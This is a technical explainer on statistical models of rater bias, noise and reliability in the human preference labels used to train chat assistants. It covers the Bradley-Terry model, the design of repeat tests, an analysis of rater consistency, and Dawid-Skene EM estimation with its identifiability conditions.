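# Modelling rater bias and noise to recover the preferences behind human labels

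## What raters' labels contain and what could be recovered from them

Companies that build chat assistants pay people, known as raters, to choose the better of two responses to the same question or to score a single response. Each recorded judgement is a label, and the companies use the labels to train the assistant. Raters misread, tire, know too little about some subjects and have their own habits, so a label is an imperfect record of what the rater would endorse on reflection. A rater model is a statistical model that estimates how each person's labels depart from some target, such as the correct answer or the rater's settled opinion, and uses that estimate to recover the target. The statistical methods predate chat assistants. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of paired comparisons in 1952, and in 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates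 the true answers and the raters' error rates together.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Raters' labels shape the assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example responses, use comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which response people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or safety.

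One example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied with only the name of a former president, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the longer reply. The label records that choice but not the reason, which could have been the reply's correctness, length or cautious tone.

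A reward model takes a question and a response and returns one number, r. The Bradley-Terry rule connects these numbers to choices:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If response 1 has a reward of 2.0 and response 2 a reward of 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the rule gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, that a rater chooses response 1. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave that probability unchanged, so even a very large number of comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. Training applies the rule in reverse by searching for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. If 69 of every 100 raters choose response 1, the estimated difference is about 0.8.

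This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) showed the consequence in *BA-DPO*, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. They ended each response in a corpus with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured certain signatures by about 1.0 on the reward scale, which produces a 73% preference between two otherwise equal responses. The language model started out balanced, but after training it gave the favoured kind of signature a probability of 0.96.

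The growth from 73% to 96% follows from the training mathematics. A reward advantage of c multiplies the model's odds of producing a response by e^(c/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With β = 0.5, an advantage of 1.0 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and turns an even chance into 88%. Because Ferrara and colleagues planted the signature bias themselves, their experiment shows how amplification works but not how strong such biases are in real pools. They also found that DPO picked up a preference for longer answers from real raters. To check for amplification in reward models, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how closely a stylistic feature tracks the raters' choices with how closely it tracks the model's scores. A much closer match with the scores suggests that training has magnified a slight habit in the data.

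### The parts of a score

Take a question with a definite answer: how long do cooked leftovers keep in the refrigerator? One response consists of three confident, well-organised paragraphs on cooling, containers and reheating, and gives the figure as ten days. The other reads "three to four days", which is the standard advice in the United States. The score that a rater in effect gives each response is a sum:

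score = quality + shared bias + individual bias + taste + noise

The choice depends on the difference between the two sums. The amounts below are invented, and a positive number favours the long response.

| Part | How it enters this comparison | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The long response is wrong on the one fact the user asked for; its other advice makes up some of the loss | −1.0 |
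| Shared bias | Every rater in the pool trusts fluent, detailed prose more than its accuracy deserves | +1.2 |
| Individual bias | This rater leans towards whichever response is on the left, here the long one | +0.2 |
| Taste | This rater likes to have reasons along with an answer, and stands by that | +0.4 |
| Noise | A skipped line, a wrong click, tiredness | differs each time |

The four steady parts add up to 0.8, but noise leaves the outcome uncertain. The Bradley-Terry rule adds a random draw from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution to this difference, and the rater chooses the long response whenever the total is above zero. That happens 69% of the time, so the same rater would choose the short response in about 31 of 100 fresh readings.

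When many people judge the pair, their noise averages out. Individual biases also cancel if some raters lean left and others right, and tastes cancel if as many raters like brevity as like detail. This leaves −1.0 + 1.2 = +0.2, or about a 55% preference for the long response with the wrong figure. Hiring more raters makes the estimate of 0.2 more precise but does not move it towards −1.0, where only 27% would choose that response. Nobody can tell from the labels alone that the 0.2 contains a bias.

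Raters' shared preference for long answers with errors in them is well documented, though its size is hard to estimate. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions with faults they specified, then collected comparisons from 377 crowd workers and 20 experts. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, which put the Bradley-Terry model on a scale where a 400-point gap means tenfold odds of being preferred. Among crowd workers, correct answers of about 50 words rated 970. Answers twice as long rated 1074 with one minor factual error and 1025 with several major errors. These ratings imply that a crowd worker would prefer the longer answer to the short correct one about 65% of the time when it had one minor error, and about 58% of the time when it had several major errors.

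The experts' ratings for the same kinds of answer were 1029, 1137 and 892. Like the crowd workers, the experts chose the long answer with a minor error about 65% of the time, but they chose the one with major errors only 31% of the time. Their ratings are based on just 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so small differences between them mean little. Some of the preference for length is reasonable, since a longer answer can be more useful and the minor errors were things like an invented name. That is a much weaker justification for the crowd workers' preference for answers with several major errors.

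Tone affects raters' judgements separately from length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than experts did, and the gap widened when the responses were assertive and narrowed when they were not. In a small study of programming answers, participants overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, which *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) attributes to the answers' comprehensive and articulate style. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants preferred a false answer to a true but uninformative one in 273 of 400 choices. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each person made five choices, so the 400 are not independent, and someone might sensibly find an uninformative truth useless. Length and accuracy do conflict in ordinary model output, however. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form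 Factuality* (2025), models add more speculative details as their answers get longer, and so make more factual errors.

Individual bias and taste are harder to tell apart, since both make one rater differ steadily from the others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates them by whether the rater would stand by the label. In one example, two raters disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each later confirms their answer, so they differ in taste. In another, both raters consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them regularly misses it, labels a sarcastic remark as harmless and rejects that label on review. This is individual bias, because the rater falls short of their own standard. The paper also includes the difficulty of the item, which can lead every rater to make the same mistake. In the sum above, such a mistake counts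 as shared bias.

Some of the literature uses "noise" in a wider sense. The framework of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies to cancer treatment, counts steady differences between judges as noise: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Level noise is the difference between judges in overall severity. It affects scores but doesn't affect comparisons, because a harsh rater marks down both responses equally. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases. One example, from *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), is which attributes a judge values most, and this comes close to taste. Only occasion noise, the effect of things like fatigue, is noise in the narrower sense of an error that averages out when the same person judges again.

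### Three meanings of "underlying preference"

Researchers trying to recover the preference behind a label may want the correct answer, the rater's own stable preference, or the preference the rater would have if informed and consistent. Each of these targets gives a different result for the leftovers pair.

If the target is the correct answer, the short response is better whatever anyone thinks of it, and the labels are evidence about a fact. The suitable model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and gives each rater parameters for how often and in which direction they err. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces this family of models back to Dawid and Skene. These models treat all disagreement as error, so they estimate a rater who simply likes detail as unreliable.

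A rater's own stable preference is what that person would choose again next month, or if the question were worded differently. A rater who picks the ten-day response every time has a stable preference for it, mistaken or not. Modelling this preference requires a separate hidden value for each rater and item, which Chew and colleagues write as a value common to the population plus that rater's own deviation. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes an extreme version in which every label is a valid judgement and contains no noise. That assumption is too strong, because even in subjective tasks some disagreement comes from inattention or unclear instructions, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how consistent each rater was and used that to separate stable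 opinions from noise. When they tested a classifier of toxic comments against the opinions of individual raters, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some raters may have no stable preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that a genuine preference stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. They contrast this with the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave close to random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. A model that assumes stable preferences will still produce an estimate for such people.

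The informed preference is what the rater would choose after learning that ten days is wrong and thinking the matter through. Most people would then choose the short response, though a rater who likes detail might prefer a corrected version of the long one. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguished informed from actual preferences and argued that ethics and welfare economics should rest on informed ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers informed preferences as a goal for AI but notes a drawback, which is that finding them requires a "corrective lens or filter" over the preferences people actually show, so observation alone is not enough. A model with this target needs an explicit rule for how a person's preferences and beliefs lead to choices, including mistaken ones, and some knowledge of what the rater did not know. The target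 would also still include harmful preferences, since a well-informed person can want something harmful.

What counts as an error in the same data depends on the target. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 items on which four raters had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later the same raters reviewed the labels and the written explanations without knowing whose they were. Measured against the consensus label, errors depended mainly on the item, with a standard deviation in log-odds of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between raters. When the researchers counted as errors only the cases where raters rejected their own labels in the blind review, the standard deviation between items fell to almost zero (0.05) and the one between raters rose to 1.19. The last figure is rough because there were only four raters, but the reversal is large. When two correct responses differ only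 in length, there is no correct answer to recover, and a model that assumes there is one would treat differences in raters' taste as differences in their competence.

### Three raters

Suppose that raters A, B and C compare the same set of response pairs. Each pair has a consensus answer, which is the response that a rater model would recover as the better one from the pattern of agreement among raters. A rater's reliability is the probability that they pick the consensus answer. It is 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C, and would be 0.5 for someone choosing at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, each rater's reliability is the same for every pair, easy or hard.

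A single number per rater doesn't show why a rater departs from the consensus. C's 0.6 could come from haste, which is noise, or from a consistent preference for brief answers that A and B do not share. A rater with high reliability can also be wrong. If all three raters trust fluent prose too much, the consensus on the leftovers pair could be the ten-day response, and A would then choose the wrong answer more often than B or C. In practice, the developer sees only which response each rater chose and has to estimate the reliabilities from those choices.

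## Collecting labels that show how consistent each rater is

How well a developer can estimate the reliabilities of A, B and C depends on who judged which pairs and how often. Collecting more labels cannot make up for a bad design, so the developer has to settle the design before anyone starts rating.

### What the data must contain

The simplest requirement is a code that identifies the rater behind each label. Without it, a developer can estimate what share of labels favours a response, but not an individual rater's traits, such as A's reliability or C's taste for brevity. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every score in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to a pseudonymous profile of the rater. They identify limited information about raters as one of the gaps in other feedback datasets.

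Several people also have to judge the same item. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which gives the probability of each label (first response better, second better, or a tie) for each possible true answer. The method learns these probabilities from agreement among people who judged the same pair. With one label per pair, there is no agreement to learn from. If the first response is better in half of the pairs, a perfect rater and someone tossing a coin both choose it about half the time, so their labels alone can't distinguish them.

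Different groups of raters also need to judge some of the same responses. Suppose A and B score one batch of responses, D and E score another, and the second batch averages 15 points lower. D and E may be harsher, or their responses may be worse. A model in which the raters are 15 points harsher predicts exactly the same scores as one in which the responses are 15 points worse, so more data of this kind can't distinguish the two explanations. Having both groups score some of the same responses can. A rater's harshness doesn't affect comparisons, but without common pairs a developer still can't tell whether one group is less reliable or had closer pairs to judge.

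To separate noise from a rater's steady tendencies, the developer has to show the same item to the same person twice. That would show whether C's errors come from haste or from a liking for brevity. If the errors of a rater with reliability p are pure noise, independent from one reading to the next, then

P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

This gives 82% for A, 58% for B and 52% for C. If C's errors come from a steady preference for brevity instead, C will make the same choice nearly every time. Twenty repeated pairs are enough to tell 52% from nearly 100%, since with that many, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 11 percentage points. Telling B from C would take about 550 repeats from each. For scores, the noise in a single reading can be estimated as the standard deviation of the differences between first and second readings, divided by √2.

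Repeating an item exactly cannot measure a rater's sensitivity to wording, because the wording affects both answers in the same way. Measuring it requires two versions of the item that ask for the same thing in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking whether a response is helpful and whether it assists the user effectively. Asking whether a response is accurate, and then whether it is accurate and complete, would not work, because the second question adds a criterion.

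Finally, the developer should randomise the order of the responses and record it. In the leftovers example, the rater leaned left by 0.2 on the reward scale and the long response was on the left. If the long response were always on the left, no analysis could separate the lean from the rater's liking for the response. With random positions, the rater chooses the long response 69% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. These rates correspond to reward differences of 0.8 and 0.4. Half the gap, 0.2, is the lean, and the average, 0.6, is the preference without it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare four models, randomised the models' positions on the screen and the order of the topics, and hid the models' names.

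Few public datasets meet all of these requirements. PRISM raters wrote their own prompts, so they have few items in common, and the design included no deliberate repeats. PRISM-X brought back 530 of the original 1,500 raters after two years, but they judged responses from a new set of models, so the study does not show whether they would give the same scores again. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, but nobody scored the same prompt twice. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, more widely used feedback datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or time records that these checks need.

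Repeats are cheap to add. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater does not just remember the earlier answer. In their costing, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, and 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. This plan gives each of the 10,000 items to only one rater, so it would measure each rater's noise but not the agreement between raters. Having all five raters label 500 of those items would add another $1,000.

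### Searching existing data for repeats

Almost no dataset contains deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM and PluriHarms. They used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. They kept pairs that the same person had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In total, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

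Both rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the rest, the rater gave different scores to different answers, as the study asked. The paper reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall. The 56% is close to the 55% in a robustness check with 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold. With so many pairs, most are probably different models' answers to the same prompt.

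The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. For four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. A rater who scores the second prompt 20 points higher is responding to a real difference. Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" gaps were in the expected direction.

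The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent. In 281 judgements of these pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. That person was probably being inconsistent, but the average scores for the two versions also differed, at 80 and 65, and a reader might reasonably see sabotage in one and careless engineering in the other. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may reflect raters disagreeing with that researcher.

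The 15-point cut-off is roughly one standard deviation of raters' score shifts. If those shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them would exceed it, so a rate near a third is not surprising in itself. Gaps above 30 points are more informative, although they also depend on where the scores fall on the scale. Both versions of the harmless question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6 out of 100, and 89% of raters scored them within 15 points of each other. Scores near the end of a scale have little room to differ, so this agreement is weak evidence that people judged carefully.

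### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The remedy for inconsistent answers depends on their cause. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers have found that the distribution of answers changes sharply when they offer "I don't know" as an option. A constructed preference is formed while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone may judge a treatment differently when a doctor describes it as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. People also sometimes choose one option over another but score the other higher, so the preference that appears can depend on whether raters compare options or score them.

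To see which causes applied, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt differently. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers sorted the cases by content type, response quality, score pattern, whether reasonable criteria conflicted and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference.

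| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

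The table cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers included only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. A person who scored the same reply 80 and 82 would not appear in it. The cases are also not all independent, because the three scores for the "Hello" reply probably supply three of the 44. The researchers classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they could see no basis for a preference about them. The link they report between generic content and non-attitudes is therefore largely a result of how they classified the cases.

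Some of the 44 "repeats" may also have been scored together on one screen rather than on separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, raters saw two responses sampled from the same model, and for a simple message these could have been identical. In the first turn, raters scored up to four responses at once, so the same greeting could have been the best of one set and the worst of another. Raters moved a slider without seeing the number, so they could not have deliberately reproduced an earlier score exactly.

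Despite these problems, the distinction helps in deciding what to do with labels. Suppose half the raters prefer response 1 with a reward difference of 0.8, and so choose it 69% of the time, while the other half have no view and choose at random. Together they choose it 59.5% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry rule converts to a reward difference of about 0.38, so the random labels have roughly halved the estimate. The error is worse if raters without a view tend to pick the response on the left or the one with more confident wording, because their choices then favour one side.

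Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. For constructed preferences, they suggest improving the question and interpreting the answers with caution. They consider it defensible to infer a weak preference if a person would choose one response in 75% of contexts. They also suggest that raters who agree with themselves only about half the time are probably giving non-attitudes, but in a binary repeat test a weak preference can look similar. By the formula above, someone with a steady 69% preference for one response would make the same choice twice only 57% of the time.

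### Whether consistent raters judge differently

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors in unreliable labels do not cancel out in PluriHarms, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those in the other half.

This comparison uses no repeated items. The researchers sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy and child harm, and looked at each person's scores within every theme where they had rated at least five prompts. They computed

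inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

where the random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio well below 1 means that the person gave similar scores throughout the theme, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a stable preference. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. A careful rater should give the prompts on one theme different scores, and this method can count that care as inconsistency.

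Dividing by the rater's own variance mostly rules out the simplest version of one possible explanation for the 13-point gap, that harsh raters look consistent because they score everything near the maximum. If someone scores all 150 prompts between 90 and 100, both variances are small and the ratio stays near 1.

The same problem arises when a person reaches the maximum on some themes but not others. Suppose two raters' scores across all prompts each have a variance of 1,000. On a theme with five prompts, one rater gives 100 to each, for a ratio of 0. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which vary about as much as a random five of that rater's scores, for a ratio of about 1. The first rater counts as more consistent and is 40 points harsher on average, but the second may have judged the prompts more carefully. Nobody has shown how much of the 13-point gap arises in this way. In the paper's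 own statistical model, the ratio varied more between themes (a variance of 0.036) than between raters (0.008), as one would expect if it depended heavily on how widely the prompts in each theme ranged.

To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers simulated small panels. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They compared panels drawn from all the raters with panels drawn from only the more consistent half or only the less consistent half. The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

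The detailed results support a smaller figure. Of 150 prompts, panels of consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 (11.3%) and panels of inconsistent raters changed it on 11 (7.3%). The headline figure seems to be the sum of the two, but the effect of filtering is the 11.3%. Even that would be hard to generalise, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 64% at the middle three of eleven levels of harm, and verdicts on such prompts change easily.

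Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half the raters at random. Without that comparison, the changes can't be attributed to inconsistency. The remaining raters score 13 points higher, so some borderline verdicts would move towards "harmful" even if the removed raters had made no mistakes. Filtering by this ratio could therefore replace one group's standard of harm with another's while appearing to clean the data.

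The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model. Age, education, politics, experience of online abuse and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 raters, so a developer has to test raters to learn how consistent they are.

### Why a misread instruction passes the test

Suppose the instructions ask which response is more helpful. One rater might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on, and each could apply their own reading with perfect consistency. On the leftovers pair, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean thorough might choose the ten-day response every time, whichever response comes first.

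This person would get a perfect score on a repeat test, because the test compares their answers only with each other. Their labels would also look like evidence of a stable taste, so a developer might personalise the assistant to suit it when it would be better to clarify the instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues call this problem measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

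Detecting raters' private definitions of a criterion requires comparing raters with each other. One method, differential item functioning, compares groups of raters with similar overall scores to find items that one group scores unusually high or low. This can show that two groups understand a criterion differently, but it requires enough raters in each group and doesn't show which group is right. Interviews are a more direct check, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking 10 to 20 raters how they interpreted the criteria and reached their judgements. Replacing "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity would also leave less room for private definitions.

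## Estimating each rater's reliability when the right answer is unknown

Developers usually know neither which response in a pair is better nor how reliable each rater is. If they knew the better responses, they could measure reliability by counting each rater's errors, and if they knew each rater's reliability, they could easily weigh conflicting labels to work out which response is probably better. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, which contain errors and often have no "true" answer to check them against.

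### The model and its two steps

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each comparison i has one true answer, which nobody observes. If ties are possible, the answer can be that response 1 is better, that response 2 is better, or that they are equally good. The model's parameter π_t is the proportion of all comparisons whose true answer is t. Rater j's confusion matrix has entries C^(j)_tk, each giving the probability that the rater chooses label k when the true answer is t. For example, when response 1 is better, a rater who avoids commitment might choose it 55% of the time, call a tie 40% of the time and choose response 2 only 5% of the time. An accuracy figure of 55% would not show that this rater rarely chooses the worse response.

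The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's error says nothing about another's. The probabilities of the raters' labels can then be multiplied together. If y_ij is the label that rater j gave to comparison i,

P(all labels on comparison i) = Σ_t π_t × Π_j C^(j)_t,y_ij

where the product covers everyone who judged that comparison. Multiplying these probabilities over all comparisons gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset for given shares and confusion matrices. Fitting the model means finding the shares and matrices that make the likelihood as large as possible. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, call conditional independence debatable but point out that the model has been very useful in practice. A later section deals with what happens when the assumption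 fails.

There is no simple formula for the maximum, so Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step takes the current shares and matrices as correct and calculates the probability γ_it that the true answer to comparison i is t:

γ_it = π_t Π_j C^(j)_t,y_ij / Σ_s π_s Π_j C^(j)_s,y_ij

The maximisation step takes these probabilities as correct and re-estimates everything else:

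C^(j)_tk = (sum of γ_it over the comparisons that rater j gave label k) / (sum of γ_it over all comparisons that rater j judged)

π_t = average of γ_it over all comparisons

The maximisation step counts each rater's correct answers and errors, using fractional credit. If response 1 has a 0.8 probability of being better, a rater who chose it gets 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an error. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm converges, and Dawid and Skene describe it in their abstract as "slow but sure". But it may stop at a local peak that is lower than the highest one, so the starting point matters. The usual choice is the majority vote.

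### Recovering reliability from agreement

The running example shows why this can work. Suppose there are no ties, each response is equally likely to be the better one, and a rater's reliability p is the same whichever response is better. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls this the one-coin model, because a single biased coin for each rater determines whether the label is right.

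Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

It helps to put reliability on a scale where 0 means guessing, 1 means always right and −1 means always wrong. With u = 2p − 1, the formula becomes

2a − 1 = u_i × u_j

Suppose the developer finds that A and B agree on 66% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. The three products are then 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

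u_A² = (0.32 × 0.16) / 0.08 = 0.64, so u_A = 0.8 and p_A = 0.9

The same calculation gives u_B = 0.4 and u_C = 0.2, so the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. These match the figures in the first section, and the developer has recovered them without seeing any correct answers. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) turned this calculation into an estimation method. For each rater, the method uses the two other raters whose labels are most strongly related to each other.

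Given the reliabilities, the developer can work out how far to trust each combination of labels. Suppose A picks response 1, while B and C pick response 2. If response 1 is better, A is right and the other two are wrong, so the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If response 2 is better, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The probability that response 1 is better is therefore 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72, even though most of the raters chose response 2.

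| Who agrees | Share of pairs | Probability that A's choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 39% | 0.97 |
| A and B, against C | 27% | 0.93 |
| A and C, against B | 19% | 0.85 |
| B and C, against A | 15% | 0.72 |

A weighted vote gives the same result if each rater's vote has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). Bonald and Combes prove that this rule is optimal when the reliabilities are known. A's weight is 2.20, B's is 0.85 and C's is 0.41. Because A outweighs B and C combined, the model's answer always matches A's, and the other two votes affect only its confidence. The model recovers the consensus answer on 90% of pairs, compared with 83% for a majority vote.

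The EM algorithm also reaches these reliabilities, but slowly. Starting from the majority vote, it first estimates 0.85 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.73 for C. The estimates for B and C are too high because B and C form the majority whenever they agree. Three rounds later the estimates are 0.82, 0.75 and 0.62. A's choice becomes more likely than not when B and C oppose it only in the sixth round, and the estimates need many more rounds to get close to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

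These figures assume that the developer knows the agreement rates exactly. In practice, the estimate of A's reliability is imprecise because it involves dividing by 0.08, the product for B and C, which is small and uncertain. If all three raters have judged the same 1,000 pairs, the standard error of A's reliability is about 0.08. With 10,000 pairs it is about 0.02. Bonald and Combes show that the number of pairs needed grows with 1 / (u_B u_C)², whatever the method. If each rater judges only a random tenth of the pairs, any two raters have about one pair in 100 in common, so the developer needs about 100 times as many pairs.

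Researchers can check how much the method helps on tasks with known answers. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues report results on three datasets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On 108 images of birds, the majority vote was wrong on 21% and Dawid and Skene's method on 12%, a difference of ten images. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid and Skene's method reduced the error rate from 10.3% to 7.3%. On about 19,000 judgements of whether a document was relevant to a search, it reduced the error rate from 35% to 30%. A more elaborate model doesn't guarantee an improvement. One method that relies on a matrix decomposition got 49% of the sentence questions wrong, close to the rate expected from guessing.

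### Why the model must assume that raters beat chance

The agreement rates depend only on products of two u values, and changing the sign of both leaves a product unchanged. So reliabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 fit the labels from A, B and C exactly as well as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Under the reversed solution, every consensus answer switches to the other response, and the probability of response 1 in the disputed pair falls from 0.72 to 0.28. More labels can't show which solution is right, because both assign the same probability to every possible set of labels.

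The developer needs an assumption to rule out the reversed solution. Bonald and Combes assume that the average of u across the pool is positive, which is weaker than assuming that every rater beats chance. A pool with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 meets the weaker assumption but not the stronger one. The last rater's weight would be ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, so the model would count that person's vote for one response as weak evidence for the other. According to a survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, it is also enough to know that one particular rater is right more than half the time. A developer who starts the EM algorithm from the majority vote implicitly makes a similar assumption.

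The assumption is reasonable for raters answering ordinary questions. It is riskier for questions like the one about leftovers, where most raters may choose a persuasive wrong answer. If most raters are usually wrong about such questions, the assumption leads to the reversed solution, which fits the labels perfectly.

### What the identifiability theorems require

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Reliabilities can fail to be identifiable because of the sign problem or because too few raters are informative. Suppose the developer has only A and B, who agree 66% of the time. The product of their u values is 0.32, which fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, 0.78 and 0.78, or 1.0 and 0.66. Bonald and Combes prove that, in the one-coin model, reliabilities are identifiable only if at least three raters do something other than guess, and that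 this is enough once the sign is fixed. Their proof assumes that each answer is equally common. Randomising the order of the responses makes this true for comparisons without ties.

With more than two possible answers, each rater's labels must carry more information. According to the survey, the labels of three raters who have judged enough of the same items determine the model if each rater's confusion matrix is non-singular, meaning that their labels separate all the possible true answers from one another. A rater who never answers "tie" fails this condition, however good they are at spotting the better response. Even when the condition holds, it is still unclear which recovered category corresponds to which answer, as in the sign problem. Three possible answers can be matched to the categories in six ways, and researchers usually choose the one in which raters mostly give the right label.

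Estimating how often each combination of three raters' labels occurs takes a lot of data. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues showed that agreement between pairs of raters can be enough, but this requires a stronger condition. For every possible answer, some rater must almost never give that answer when another is correct. For ties, this would be a person who says "tie" only when the responses are equally good. These specialists must also have judged some of the same items as the other raters. Since nobody knows in advance who the specialists are, the researchers suggest assigning work so that every two raters share some items.

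Their more accurate algorithm required two separate groups of raters, each with a specialist for every answer. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, needed only one specialist for each answer in the whole pool. They also showed how to estimate the agreement rates of two raters who have never judged the same item, using two other raters who have items in common with them.

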